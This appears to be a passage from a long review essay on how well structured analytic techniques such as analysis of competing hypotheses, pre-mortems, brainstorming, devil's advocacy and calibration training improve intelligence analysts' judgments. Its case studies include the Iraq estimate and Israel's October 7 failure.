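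Sincere dissent has limits too. The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists sincerely dissented about Iraq's tubes, but most agencies still treated the tubes as compelling evidence. Nemeth's dissenters were one voice among four, speaking to someone with no career or institutional stake in the answer. De Dreu and Weingart add that disagreement before a discussion seems to help a group decide well, but that the benefit breaks down quickly as conflict intensifies.

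### The pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in 2007 as a tool for project managers. *The premortem*, a chapter by Collins in an online text, describes the steps. After a briefing on the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Members write down on their own every reason they can think of, including reasons they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness. They read these out one at a time, starting with the project manager, who then uses the list to strengthen the plan. Because the leader has asked for reasons, members can predict failure without seeming disloyal.

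Klein supported the technique with a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. According to his article, imagining that an event had already happened improved people's ability to "correctly identify reasons" for it by 30%. Collins points out that participants gave about 30% more reasons, but the experiment did not assess whether those reasons were any good.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the pre-mortem in 2010. They asked 178 university students to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Each student used one of five methods, including a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. The pre-mortem lowered students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. After students proposed solutions to the problems they had found, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

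Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. Nobody carried out the lockdown plan, so the experiment cannot show whether the students ended up closer to the truth. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) has the same limitation. The researchers asked 53 students about a university's plan to make everyone change their email password after a security breach. Some imagined that the plan had failed completely, some that it had succeeded completely, and some did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most among those who had imagined failure, a large effect (*d* = 0.81). In a second experiment with 43 students, doing the pre-mortem alone or in a group made no significant difference.

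Two other studies came closer to measuring performance. Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan*, whose published version Collins describes, compared the pre-mortem with brainstorming for finding project risks. The study gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. The plan came from a real case in which some serious problems had surprised the planners. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which technique each team had used, scored the risks for creativity and plausibility and checked them against what had actually gone wrong. The pre-mortem teams found more good-quality risks and were more likely to name the ones the real planners had missed. This is about as close as research on the pre-mortem has come to testing accuracy, although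 the study covers only one scenario.

The second study followed 52 Army cadets through six timed field exercises. Their teams used a pre-mortem for half of them and the standard military way of evaluating a plan for the other half. With the pre-mortem, teams committed fewer fouls and got stuck on one approach less often, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), which summarizes three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants in all, reports the least encouraging results. People predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they could solve. Those who imagined failing became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined success. But they also put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and were no more likely to act to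 improve their results. This side effect matters less to an analyst judging a foreign government's plans than to people judging their own.

### Brainstorming and scenarios

Artner and colleagues define structured brainstorming as a group discussion for generating ideas, which analysts often use to begin work on a complex or controversial question. Researchers have run experiments on brainstorming for decades. The best ones test whether, for example, five people in a room think of more ideas than five people working separately, whose lists are then combined without duplicates. Comparing the group with one person would be less useful, because five people will obviously think of more.

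Keysor and colleagues cite a 1991 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, in which groups that brainstormed together produced fewer unique ideas than the same number of people working alone. Psychologists have suggested that people forget their ideas or stop looking for new ones while waiting to speak, that some members leave the work to the rest, and that some hold back ideas that might sound foolish.

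The last reason explains the traditional rule against criticising anyone's ideas. An experiment in the United States and France compared this rule with instructions to debate and even criticise, and with no special instructions. Both kinds of instruction had some value, but the groups told to debate generally did better. This agrees with Nemeth's work on dissent and suggests that politeness can harm a group more than argument does.

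Almost all of this research measured how many ideas people produced. More ideas should help with the first step of ACH, listing the hypotheses, but a longer list is useful only if it includes the right answer and the analysts then recognise it. The evidence so far suggests that an office that wants a wide range of hypotheses should have people write them down separately before meeting to argue about them.

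Generating more possibilities can also make forecasts worse. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments, described in a 2005 book by Philip Tetlock, in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. A likely cause is the unpacking effect that appeared in the British trial of ACH, since scenarios also lead people to judge possibilities one at a time. Heuer and Pherson reply that agencies do not use scenarios as predictions. This is partly fair, but a policymaker who reads four vivid scenarios will still form some view of which is most likely.

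### A flexible technique and a question-defining one

The trouble with structured techniques may be the rigid order of their steps. A team led from Syracuse University and funded by IARPA built a web application called TRACE on that idea. After interviewing nine current and former analysts, the team designed it to support several parts of reasoning without imposing a fixed sequence. A trial published online in 2020 compared TRACE with unaided reasoning and with a typical technique whose steps come in a set order. The participants were Americans with at least a bachelor's degree, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They worked on invented cases, and the team scored their reasoning using a codebook and a key for each case. TRACE led to better reasoning than either alternative.

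The team registered its plans before the trial, but it was testing its own invention on people who were not analysts. One comparison group worked outside the application, and in 40 cases, 36 of them on one problem, some of its participants could add comments to the source documents. This gave them help the team had not intended.

The choice of measure matters more. In a 2009 lecture, Heuer said accuracy was a poor test of a technique, because circumstances change after an analyst makes a judgment and it is hard to call a probability right or wrong. He preferred to assess the quality of the analysis, as the TRACE team did. Their trial shows that a flexible procedure improved the written argument, but it provides little evidence about whether the conclusions were more often true.

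Nelson, Maresca and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs) as a Support System*, measured whether people reached the correct answer. They tested the Method for Defining Analytical Questions (MDAQ), which Air Force specialists devised. An analyst using it finds an indicator and links it to a person, place or event before proposing an answer, then repeats the process. The researchers gave 75 people on Mechanical Turk a short mystery story with four subtle clues. Three clues each ruled out a possible solution, and the fourth, the hardest to read, pointed to the culprit. A third of the participants used MDAQ, and a third simply read the story and answered. The rest used "scaffolding", which asked them to state the problem, then propose, justify and evaluate a solution before answering.

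| | Solved the mystery | Found the decisive clue | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDAQ | 6 of 25 (24%) | 1 of 25 | about 21 minutes |
| Scaffolding | 15 of 25 (60%) | 11 of 25 | about 15 minutes |
| No technique | 6 of 25 (24%) | 1 of 25 | about 11 minutes |

MDAQ took almost twice as long as using no technique and did not help participants reach the right answer. If the story had four possible solutions, as the clues suggest, then 24% is about what guessing would produce. The researchers note that four of the five participants who attempted MDAQ four times, as its designers intended, were right. But these five chose to persist, and people who persist with a puzzle may be better at it anyway.

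Scaffolding did much better, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. Extra time does not explain it, because the MDAQ group spent longer still. The result is evidence in favour of structure, and scaffolding was the simpler of the two procedures. Participants had to propose an answer, give reasons for it, then check it. But the result rests on a single five-minute mystery written at a fifth-grade reading level. The researchers say that scaffolding may help less as material becomes more complex, and intelligence reporting is much harder than this story.

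### Coulthart's review of twelve techniques

Stephen Coulthart's doctoral dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* (2015), evaluated 12 core techniques through a systematic review, in which a researcher searches the literature by fixed rules and then judges how strongly the studies support each claim. He drew on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and published the evaluation as a journal article in 2017. He found "moderate to strong" evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. The other nine techniques did not reach that grade, which may mean only that few people had studied them.

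His more detailed findings are less favourable to the techniques as agencies teach them. Face-to-face collaboration made people less creative, which favours brainstorming on paper over brainstorming in a meeting. Conflict tended to improve analysis, which is the main argument for devil's advocacy, but this doesn't show whether the conflict has to be real. Weighting the evidence appeared to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis. A small experiment with 21 graduate students of intelligence supported the findings on creativity and weighting.

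The finding on weighting is hard to reconcile with his good grade for ACH, given Heuer's scoring rule. If the benefit comes from the weighing, an analyst could get it without marking minuses or adding up columns.

Mandel and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about ACH because it had not made analysts more accurate in their British trial. Coulthart finished his dissertation before that trial and most of the other direct tests. A later review of the same three techniques, which could take those tests into account, found support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy but none for ACH.

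## How do agencies use the techniques, and what do defenders claim for them?

In experiments, researchers ask people to use a technique, but many analysts never use one at work. For the dissertation in which he reviewed 12 techniques, Coulthart also surveyed 80 analysts at one American intelligence agency and then interviewed 15 of them. One in three said they had never used the techniques.

### Who uses them

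Coulthart used Cramér's V to measure how strongly different factors were associated with analysts' use of the techniques. The statistic runs from 0, when two answers are unrelated, to 1, when one fully determines the other. Training had the strongest association with use (0.41). Analysts who thought the techniques valuable were also more likely to use them, but that association was weaker (0.23) and only just statistically significant. He found no significant association between use and time pressure (*p* = .74).

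The result on time is surprising, because lack of time is the usual excuse for not using the techniques. Heuer's colleagues gave it in the 1980s, and nearly everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed in 2014 said that many analysts found the techniques too slow, especially for short, urgent papers. Both findings could be right. If almost everyone in an agency is short of time, time pressure won't distinguish users from non-users. It is also easier to tell a manager "I was too busy" than "I don't think it works". And a survey of 80 people could miss a modest effect.

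Training may lead analysts to use the techniques, or analysts who already like them may sign up for the courses. At the European Union's intelligence analysis centre in Brussels, most of the eleven analysts who answered a questionnaire had received some training, yet they made little use of the techniques. The centre's head of analysis thought the techniques suited longer projects and experienced users, not daily work. Coulthart and two colleagues later ran a small survey at an American fusion centre, an office where federal, state and local agencies pool information about threats. Coulthart wrote that most analysts there thought the techniques useful, "just not for them".

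### What RAND found in 63 papers

Self-reports are a weak guide to use, so Artner and colleagues also read finished intelligence and looked for signs of a technique.

| Papers | Number read | Used a technique | Which techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments posted during two weeks of July 2014 | 29 | 6 | Scenarios (3), assumptions check, Team A/Team B, indicators |
| National Intelligence Council products posted in July 2014 | 14 | 4 | Scenarios (2), a "what if" exercise, indicators |
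| Random sample of DIA and CIA papers from 2013 on four issues | 20 | 8 | Scenarios (5), brainstorming, indicators, historical analogies |

Together that makes 18 of the 63 papers, or 29%, and ten of the 18 used scenarios. The researchers list none that used ACH, although they name it among the four most common techniques. Some analysts may have filled in a matrix without mentioning it. The researchers thought unreported use of any technique was unlikely in most of the CIA papers, because almost all of those included a note on research methods.

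They then judged the papers against the standards in Directive 203. Authors who used a technique considered a wider range of outcomes. Authors who used none mostly gave one forecast, in which present trends continued, and left its assumptions unstated. The two sets of papers differed most on the standard for alternative analysis, and less on logical argument and on separating assumptions from judgments. On the other standards, both sets were mixed but generally successful, and the researchers admired many papers that used no technique.

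The comparison can't show that the techniques broadened the analysis. An author who writes three scenarios has by definition considered three outcomes, which accounts for part of the difference. Analysts also chose when to use a technique, and every paper that used one dealt mainly with an open question about the future, such as a country's stability, rather than a factual puzzle about the present.

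An invented example shows how much the choice of subject could matter. Suppose 20 papers look years ahead and 40 report current events. Analysts discuss alternatives in 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, whether or not they use a technique. If they use one in 15 of the long-range papers and 3 of the current ones, a reviewer would find alternatives in about 52% of the papers with a technique and 16% of those without. The difference in subjects would account for all of this threefold gap.

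The analysts who wrote the papers may also have differed. Some regional offices used the techniques heavily on hard issues for senior readers, and those offices may have had better analysts or more time. The reviewers also knew which papers had used a technique. Artner and colleagues presented the study as a pilot and warned that even a correlation with official quality scores would not establish a cause. They did not check whether any judgment had proved accurate. To test accuracy, they proposed picking questions that agencies could not answer at the time but could answer later, such as the properties of a secret weapon that an army went on to use in battle. The agencies did not fund a continuation.

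The pilot is better evidence of how analysts use the techniques. Most analysts who wrote scenarios did not explain where the scenarios came from, and the signs they told readers to watch for were sometimes too general to detect. One Council paper had a box of alternative scenarios, but none directly contradicted its main judgment, even though that judgment was made with only low to moderate confidence. A box like that satisfies a reviewer checking for alternatives but does not test the judgment.

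### Practice and the manual

Even analysts who say they are using a technique may not be following it. The US Army officers resisted ACH after training and repeated instructions, and the British analysts mostly ignored Heuer's rule after a half-day course. The British defence handbook itself departed from the manual by having analysts score each cell from 0 to 4 and add up the scores.

The two hypotheses that Mandel and colleagues used to criticise Heuer's rule had ratings of {2, 2, 2, 2, −2} for A and {0, 0, 1, 0, −1} for B. An analyst following Heuer adds up only the negative ratings, gets −2 for A and −1 for B, and prefers B. Adding two points to every rating converts them to the British scale, where A scores 16 and B scores 10, so a British analyst prefers A. Both methods are called ACH, but the two analysts would give their commanders opposite answers from the same evidence.

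Allies who share intelligence could face this problem. Kristian Gustafson, who teaches intelligence studies at Brunel University and has helped write British military intelligence doctrine, complains in an article for the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum that NATO countries have failed to agree on a common approach to structured analysis. Researchers face the problem too, because they can't tell which rule an agency's analysts apply just from its statement that they use ACH.

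Some of the drift is probably sensible. Artner and colleagues cite a 2008 critique by Tim van Gelder, who argued that ACH is cumbersome because it requires a very large number of judgments, many of which rest on unstated assumptions. With thirty reports and five hypotheses, there are 150 cells to fill in. An analyst who skips most of them may lose little, but the matrix then no longer records how the analyst reached the conclusion.

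### A standing devil's advocate in Israel

Besides techniques that analysts can choose to use, an agency can give staff the permanent job of challenging assessments, as Israel did after its military intelligence misread Egypt's intentions before the surprise attack on Yom Kippur in 1973. The next year, on the advice of the committee that investigated the failure, military intelligence created a control department to check and contradict the assessments of other branches, as Al Majalla recounts. People call it the devil's advocate unit, or Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning that the opposite turned out to be true. By the October 7 attack in 2023, it had shrunk to a handful of staff, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures*.

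In September 2023 the prevailing view was that Israel had deterred Hamas, the group ruling Gaza, and that Hamas wanted quiet. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that the unit's head disagreed. He sent notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, and made the same case at military intelligence's annual assessment session on the 26th and at a debate before the head of military intelligence the next day. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because it saw Israel moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and its own rival, the Palestinian Authority, recovering. On 7 October Hamas attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking roughly 250 hostage.

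This account comes from a letter the officer wrote on 3 December, which the Israeli broadcaster Channel 12 obtained. He had an interest in making his warnings look clear, though many recipients of the notes could check his description. In the parts made public, he reasons from Hamas's political position and does not predict a mass invasion or give a date. Senior officials ignored both notes, according to The Cipher Brief.

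A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, had been following Hamas's training. Fabian reports in *Lt. Col. Aryeh Amidror named as Gaza Division intel officer* that her unit issued a dossier on 19 September describing drills in which Hamas's elite forces practised raids on Israeli towns and army posts. Intelligence officials had held Hamas's attack plan, which they called "Jericho Wall", for more than a year. The non-commissioned officer wrote to several officers that Hamas already had forces trained to carry it out. Amidror, the intelligence officer of the army division responsible for Gaza, called her warnings "completely imaginary".

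Amidror denies that he rejected them outright. In court papers released in October 2026, which Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* summarises, he argues that he set up a discussion to challenge the assumption that Hamas would not mount a raid. In form, this was a contrarian exercise of the kind the handbooks recommend. But according to the same papers, he scheduled it for after the holidays and did not invite the woman who had given the warning, the one person known to disagree.

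Most of the official findings on October 7 come from the Israeli army's investigations of itself. A committee under the retired general Sami Turgeman spent five months on 25 internal probes and found long-standing structural, cultural and intelligence failures, Ynet reported. The army's list of six main causes, published in November 2025, began with failures of intelligence and of its basic conception of the enemy, according to *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* (Lappin, 2025). Military intelligence's investigators named groupthink and a failure of imagination, but Ynet's *Examining the failures of Israel’s intelligence on October 7* argues that they missed the real causes and remain in the old mindset.

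In *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, Hanauer and Connell (2024), two researchers at an American defence institute, blame the surprise partly on leadership. Civilian leaders moved intelligence resources away from Gaza, and defence and intelligence chiefs would not question what they believed about Hamas. Hanauer and Connell also blame the failure to apply structured techniques, which left dissenters outside any formal process. Their own evidence supports this criticism less well, because many junior analysts and border sentries had already reached the right hypothesis and reported it, but had no superior who would act on it.

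It is also unclear whether an ACH matrix would have helped. Israeli leaders thought Hamas's military activity was aspirational or for show. An analyst could have rated each exercise "consistent" with both "Hamas is posturing" and "Hamas will attack" and so deleted the row. But a group that was only posturing would probably have had little reason to rehearse holding hostages.

The unit's position may also have weakened its warnings. A department whose task is to object to every assessment will object whether the assessment is right or wrong, so a busy general learns almost nothing from its objections. Nemeth's experiments with assigned critics are consistent with this. But the unit's head seems to have meant what he wrote, and the Unit 8200 officer certainly did, and their warnings still failed. Leaders were also hearing other warnings. *Before Oct. 7, Netanyahu was repeatedly told internal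 rift emboldening enemies* (Freiberg, 2026) retells a Channel 12 report that security chiefs repeatedly told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu between March and September 2023 that Israel's internal divisions were emboldening Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas. None of those warnings specifically predicted the attack, and Netanyahu has called the report propaganda.

One disaster cannot show whether such units are worthwhile. Judging that would require knowing how many objections the unit had raised before, how many proved right and how many changed anyone's mind. A review published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point concluded that the surprise probably came from a combination of problems at the political and intelligence levels, not from one glaring failure. The case does show that an agency can receive an apt warning through its dissent procedure and carry on as before. The Cipher Brief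 proposes training every analyst in structured techniques instead of relying on lone contrarians. That might produce more warnings, but a lack of warnings was not the problem in September 2023.

### What defenders claim

Defenders seldom base their case on accuracy. Gustafson responds to the experiments by saying that critics misunderstand what the techniques are for. He calls the techniques "thinking tools" whose central value lies in the quality, transparency and defensibility of reasoning. A commander who can see the assumptions, the evidence and the rejected alternatives can judge how far to rely on an assessment. A fluent expert judgment may sound convincing but give the commander no way to check it.

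This claim has considerable merit. Readers of the Iraq estimate would have been better off with an open account of how much rested on the aluminium tubes. But the benefit depends on the account showing the reasoning the analyst actually used, and in the British trial nine of the 25 analysts trained in ACH gave an answer that their own matrix did not support. Analysts can show their reasoning without a technique, and Artner and colleagues found papers that did so by separating assumptions from judgments well. They also doubted that senior officials would have the time or inclination to follow the logic of a paper that argues for several opposed outcomes. The most likely readers of a matrix are colleagues and supervisors.

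Gustafson also argues that structured assessments help with audit, because they leave a record that reviewers can return to after events have unfolded, and analysts learn from the feedback. He says the British Cabinet Office returns to such records in formal reviews. He takes the value of feedback from Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, in which people made predictions that researchers could score. ACH gives a reviewer little to score, because it produces a column of minuses and no stated probability. The agency must also compare stated probabilities with outcomes, which the American quality reviews did not do when RAND looked in 2014. Without that comparison, an audit can confirm that an analyst considered alternatives but not whether considering them helped.

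Heuer and Pherson make a different argument, that the techniques help people work in groups. According to *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), a blogger's summary of their handbook, they saw analysis becoming more collaborative because problems cross disciplines and expertise is scattered across agencies, and they saw the techniques as a guide for that collaboration. This supports one of their best objections to the experiments, which is that most tested people working alone. The few tests on groups, of shared ACH and of brainstorming, are not encouraging, but nobody has tested working analysts coordinating a paper over several weeks.

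Defenders also say that the techniques make analysts consider more possibilities. Despite its weaknesses, RAND's pilot fits this claim better than any other evidence does. The value of considering more possibilities depends on what the intelligence is for. Artner and colleagues compare the analyst who writes scenarios to a football scout, who helps a coach prepare for an opponent and does not have to predict the score. Four scenarios may work well for a policymaker who wants to be ready for a coup, but one who has to decide today whether to evacuate an embassy needs to know how likely the coup is.

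Finally, defenders claim that the techniques do little harm and may prevent the worst errors. The Defense Intelligence Agency calls them "the best first line of defense" against common biases in one training manual. Gustafson, more cautiously, writes that even if gains in accuracy are modest, the discipline lowers the risk of catastrophic misjudgment. He suggests that a lack of structure may explain the failure to foresee the fall of Kabul in 2021, and that rigorous use of structure may explain why American and British analysts foresaw Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022 when the French, the Germans and the Ukrainian government did not.

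Those two examples are hard to use as evidence. American analysts worked under the same directive to consider alternatives in both years, so the directive alone cannot explain why they failed in one and succeeded in the other. To credit the techniques, one would need to know which analysts used them on each question, and Gustafson says only that they "may" have helped. The countries that misjudged Russia differed from the Americans in their sources and diplomacy as well as their methods. Catastrophic misjudgments are rare, so the claim is hard to test or refute.

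The suggestion that the techniques have few drawbacks is easier to check, and it is too generous. They take time, although advocates told RAND that analysts can recover it later in editing and coordination. Evidence on ACH's scoring, scenarios and devil's advocacy suggests that some techniques can also mislead. An agency that thinks it has dealt with bias may also stop looking for better methods.

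One supporter of structured methods shares that last worry, warning in an opinion article for The Cipher Brief that tradecraft, the agencies' word for their analytic standards, could become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". The same supporter hopes that AI tools will make it easy to test competing hypotheses at scale. Software might well fill in 150 cells for the analyst, but it would not fix a rule that ignores favourable evidence. If nobody had to think about the matrix, ACH would also lose most of its benefit, which comes from making an analyst stop at each row and compare the hypotheses.

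### Is bias the main problem?

The defenders and most of the experimenters assume that analysts' biases cause a large share of failures. John Gentry, a former CIA analyst who has written sceptically about the drive to professionalise analysis, does not think bias is the main problem. If he is right, a technique could eliminate analysts' confirmation bias and agencies would still fail about as often.

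The Israeli case gives this view some support. Hanauer and Connell find confirmation bias, but they also describe resources moved to other threats, poor circulation of reports, and a rigid hierarchy in which officers stifled dissent, especially from female sentries and analysts. A junior analyst cannot correct these other problems by filling in a table. The Iraq case is less clear. The official inquiries focused on errors of reasoning, and a list of assumptions might expose the kind of mistake analysts made when they misread the tubes.

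Many practitioners see value in the techniques but doubt that they can replace knowledge of a country or a weapon. In 2009 Sundri Khalsa, a Marine Corps intelligence specialist, argued for combining structure with intuition, citing studies from medicine, oil exploration and other fields in which such combinations improved results. Few of those studies dealt with the agencies' own techniques, as Artner and colleagues point out, so they are better evidence for structure in general than for any procedure in the handbooks. They do suggest that an agency can use both a matrix and an expert's intuition.

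## What has improved analysts' judgment more reliably?

Agencies chose their techniques to counter particular errors, especially overconfidence and confirmation bias. *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) argues that most biases have an opposite, so correcting for one can cause the other. It also warns that a procedure can add noise, meaning random inconsistency, such as when two analysts draw different conclusions from the same evidence, or one analyst does so on different days.

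### Overshooting and noise

Forecasters are well calibrated when events they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. If only 60% of those events happen, the forecasters are overconfident and should move their probabilities towards 50%. If 95% happen, they are underconfident, and moving towards 50% would make their calibration worse. Kelly and Mandel (2024) point out in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* that agencies often presume which way their analysts err. The worst-case thinking about Iraq that Lord Butler's committee warned of may be an example of correcting too far.

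Errors in judgment can be divided into bias and noise. Suppose four analysts estimate the probability of an event, and the correct probability is 40%. Bias is the gap between their average estimate and 40%, and noise is how far their estimates scatter around that average, measured as a standard deviation. The squared bias plus the squared noise equals the analysts' average squared error.

| | Answers (%) | Average | Bias squared | Noise | Average squared error |
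|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts work unaided | 50, 50, 70, 70 | 60 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| A warning against overestimating goes too far | 10, 10, 30, 30 | 20 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Each analyst applies a vague procedure differently | 10, 10, 70, 70 | 40 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| A manager averages the unaided answers | 60 | 60 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The warning only replaces one bias with an equal and opposite one. The vague procedure removes the bias but almost doubles the error, and an agency that checked only the average answer would call it a success. ACH could easily have the same effect as the vague procedure, because analysts decide for themselves what "consistent" means and whether a piece of evidence scores −1 or −2. Averaging removes the noise but not the bias, and it does not require analysts to think differently.

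### Correcting the answers afterwards

Mandel and colleagues tried two statistical corrections on the probabilities already given by the British analysts who had worked on the problem of the four tribes. They first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities as little as possible to make them add up to 100%. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15, or by 35%, an improvement of about one standard deviation. Dividing each probability by the analyst's total would have cut the error slightly further, to 13 points. The minimal adjustment helped the analysts trained in ACH about twice as much as the others, because their totals had been further above 100%.

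When the researchers then averaged the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts, the error fell to 9 points, 61% below where it started. Averaging a small group gave most of the benefit. Adding a second analyst and then a third each improved the result significantly, but no single addition after that did.

The researchers cautioned that averaging random numbers reduced error by a similar amount. Averages of random answers approach the same figure for every tribe, and giving every tribe an equal figure was already more accurate than most analysts' answers. Part of the gain therefore came from pulling extreme answers towards the middle, which requires no knowledge of the problem. But averaging the analysts' answers also steadily improved the ranking of the tribes, which averaging random numbers never did, so the analysts knew something about the relative probabilities that their individual inconsistency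 had hidden. Even so, the combined judgment of 50 analysts was only about as accurate as using the tribes' shares of the population as the answers.

An agency could use both corrections now. Analysts would have to state numerical probabilities for a complete set of hypotheses, with two or three colleagues doing so separately. Agencies rarely work this way. Usually one analyst writes a draft, and then colleagues and a manager review it.

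Averaging would not have rescued the Iraq estimate, because most American agencies shared the belief that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

### Short courses in probability

Mandel's 2015 lesson taught 43 analysts to turn percentages into counts of cases and arrange the counts as a tree, which made their probabilities more coherent. The invented example of the sanctioned states uses the same idea, counting the states that buy tubes and then the buyers that have a programme. Before the lesson, the analysts' probabilities for two exclusive answers added up to well under 100%. The British analysts' probabilities for the four tribes added up to more than 100%, so a general warning against giving probabilities that are too high would have helped them but harmed Mandel's group.

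The Good Judgment Project provides much stronger evidence for training. It recruited thousands of volunteers for forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence agencies sponsored over four years, and randomly assigned some of them to a course in reasoning about probability. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2023, first published in 2016) report that the course took less than an hour and made forecasts 6 to 11% more accurate than those of untrained volunteers. Among other things, the course taught people to start with how often similar events had happened.

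The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the gap between a forecast and what happened, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If untrained forecasters averaged 0.20, a 6 to 11% improvement would lower that to between 0.18 and 0.19. The gain is modest, but it appeared consistently across the tournaments, and the training took each person less than an hour.

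The designers intended the course to reduce cognitive biases, but according to Commoncog, a blog about expertise, later work showed that most of the project's methods for improving forecasts worked mainly by reducing noise. This may be because forecasters who all start from the same record of past events give answers that vary less.

Starting with past cases is called taking the outside view, and planners also do it to forecast project costs. The National Research Council's *Learning and Evaluation* (2011), a chapter of its report on the agencies, explains that people who take the inside view of a mission think through its plan, its obstacles and how events might unfold. Those who take the outside view ignore all of that and ask how often similar missions have succeeded, which generally gives better predictions. ACH has no step that prompts analysts to take the outside view.

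### What happens when training only lowers confidence

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested an even shorter lesson on a much larger group. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners at four advanced military education programmes. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as whether NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The officials were badly overconfident. When they gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true 57% of the time.

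Friedman had some of the officials, chosen at random, first spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, an improvement of about 6%. Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to greater caution. Both averages were still worse than the 0.250 that anyone would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

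That helps overconfident people, but Kelly and Mandel found that it can be a drawback for others. They studied 70 Canadian intelligence analysts who took a commercial course of six videos lasting three or four hours. Before and after the course, the analysts answered two kinds of question about the populations of large cities. For one kind, they judged whether a statement comparing two cities was true and gave their confidence, from 50 to 100%. For the other, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

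The course taught two main methods. In the first, analysts who say they are 90% sure of an answer choose between winning $1,000 if they are right and spinning a wheel that gives them a 90% chance of winning it. Anyone who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure and should lower the figure. The second was a pre-mortem on each answer.

Before the course, the analysts were overconfident when giving ranges, which were too narrow, and underconfident on true-or-false questions. The course greatly reduced their overconfidence (*d* = 1.17), but their underconfidence grew (*d* = 0.37). Analysts who improved on one kind of question were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had mainly lowered everyone's confidence and had not made analysts better at recognising when they were right. Their study had no comparison group, so some of the change might have come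 from taking the test twice, but practice alone is unlikely to explain why one bias shrank while the other grew.

Friedman cites this course as evidence that training improves accuracy, which overstates the results. The researchers would have called the course a success if they had used only the questions about ranges, but a failure if they had used only the true-or-false questions.

### Games and "consider the opposite"

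Training can also target confirmation bias directly. In the 2015 video-game experiment, Morewedge and colleagues had some participants play a training game and others watch a training video. The game reduced the biases it covered by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced them by about 19% both times.

People who have just taken such a course may recognise a test of bias, so Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) hid one in ordinary coursework. They had 290 graduate students in professional programmes solve a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Depending on the timetable, students took the debiasing training either before or after the case. Those who took it before were 29% less likely to choose the solution that confirmed the favoured hypothesis. The study tested students on a case rather than analysts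 at work, but the result is among the best evidence that such training lasts beyond the classroom.

Telling people to "consider the opposite" takes less effort. In a 1984 experiment, Lord, Lepper and Preston asked people with strong views on the death penalty to assess studies of whether it deterred crime. Telling them to ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite reduced their bias, but telling them to be fair and unbiased did not. The National Research Council describes a similar exercise for physicians who already knew the outcome of a case. They listed reasons why each of several diagnoses might have been right, then said how probable they would have thought each one beforehand. This reduced hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that one would have predicted the result. The Council's explanation is that people easily find reasons for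 the answer they favour, but can find contrary reasons if someone requires them to.

Friedman's survey gives another reason to ask about alternatives. He wrote two opposite versions of 280 questions and gave them to different officials. For example, some were asked how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others were asked the reverse. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, but they added up to 110% overall and exceeded 100% for 244 of the questions. People tended to overestimate the probability of whichever statement they were asked about. An office that asks only whether tubes are for centrifuges will therefore probably overestimate the chance that they are. ACH's first step, listing every hypothesis, guards against this error, even though ACH's scoring does not help.

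Kelly and Mandel, however, report little evidence that encouraging people to consider alternatives to their best guess improves calibration. Whether it helps seems to depend on what people are asked to do. Lord's participants and the physicians had to argue for another answer, which takes more effort than acknowledging that there might be one.

### Scored forecasts

Training changes how analysts first approach a problem, but they need feedback to find out whether their judgments are still accurate. Weather forecasters, expert bridge players and professional horse-race handicappers are well calibrated, and the National Research Council notes that they all receive a lot of good feedback on their judgments. They find out quickly and clearly whether their predictions were right. Even they can become overconfident, as the handicappers Heuer describes did when they received more information.

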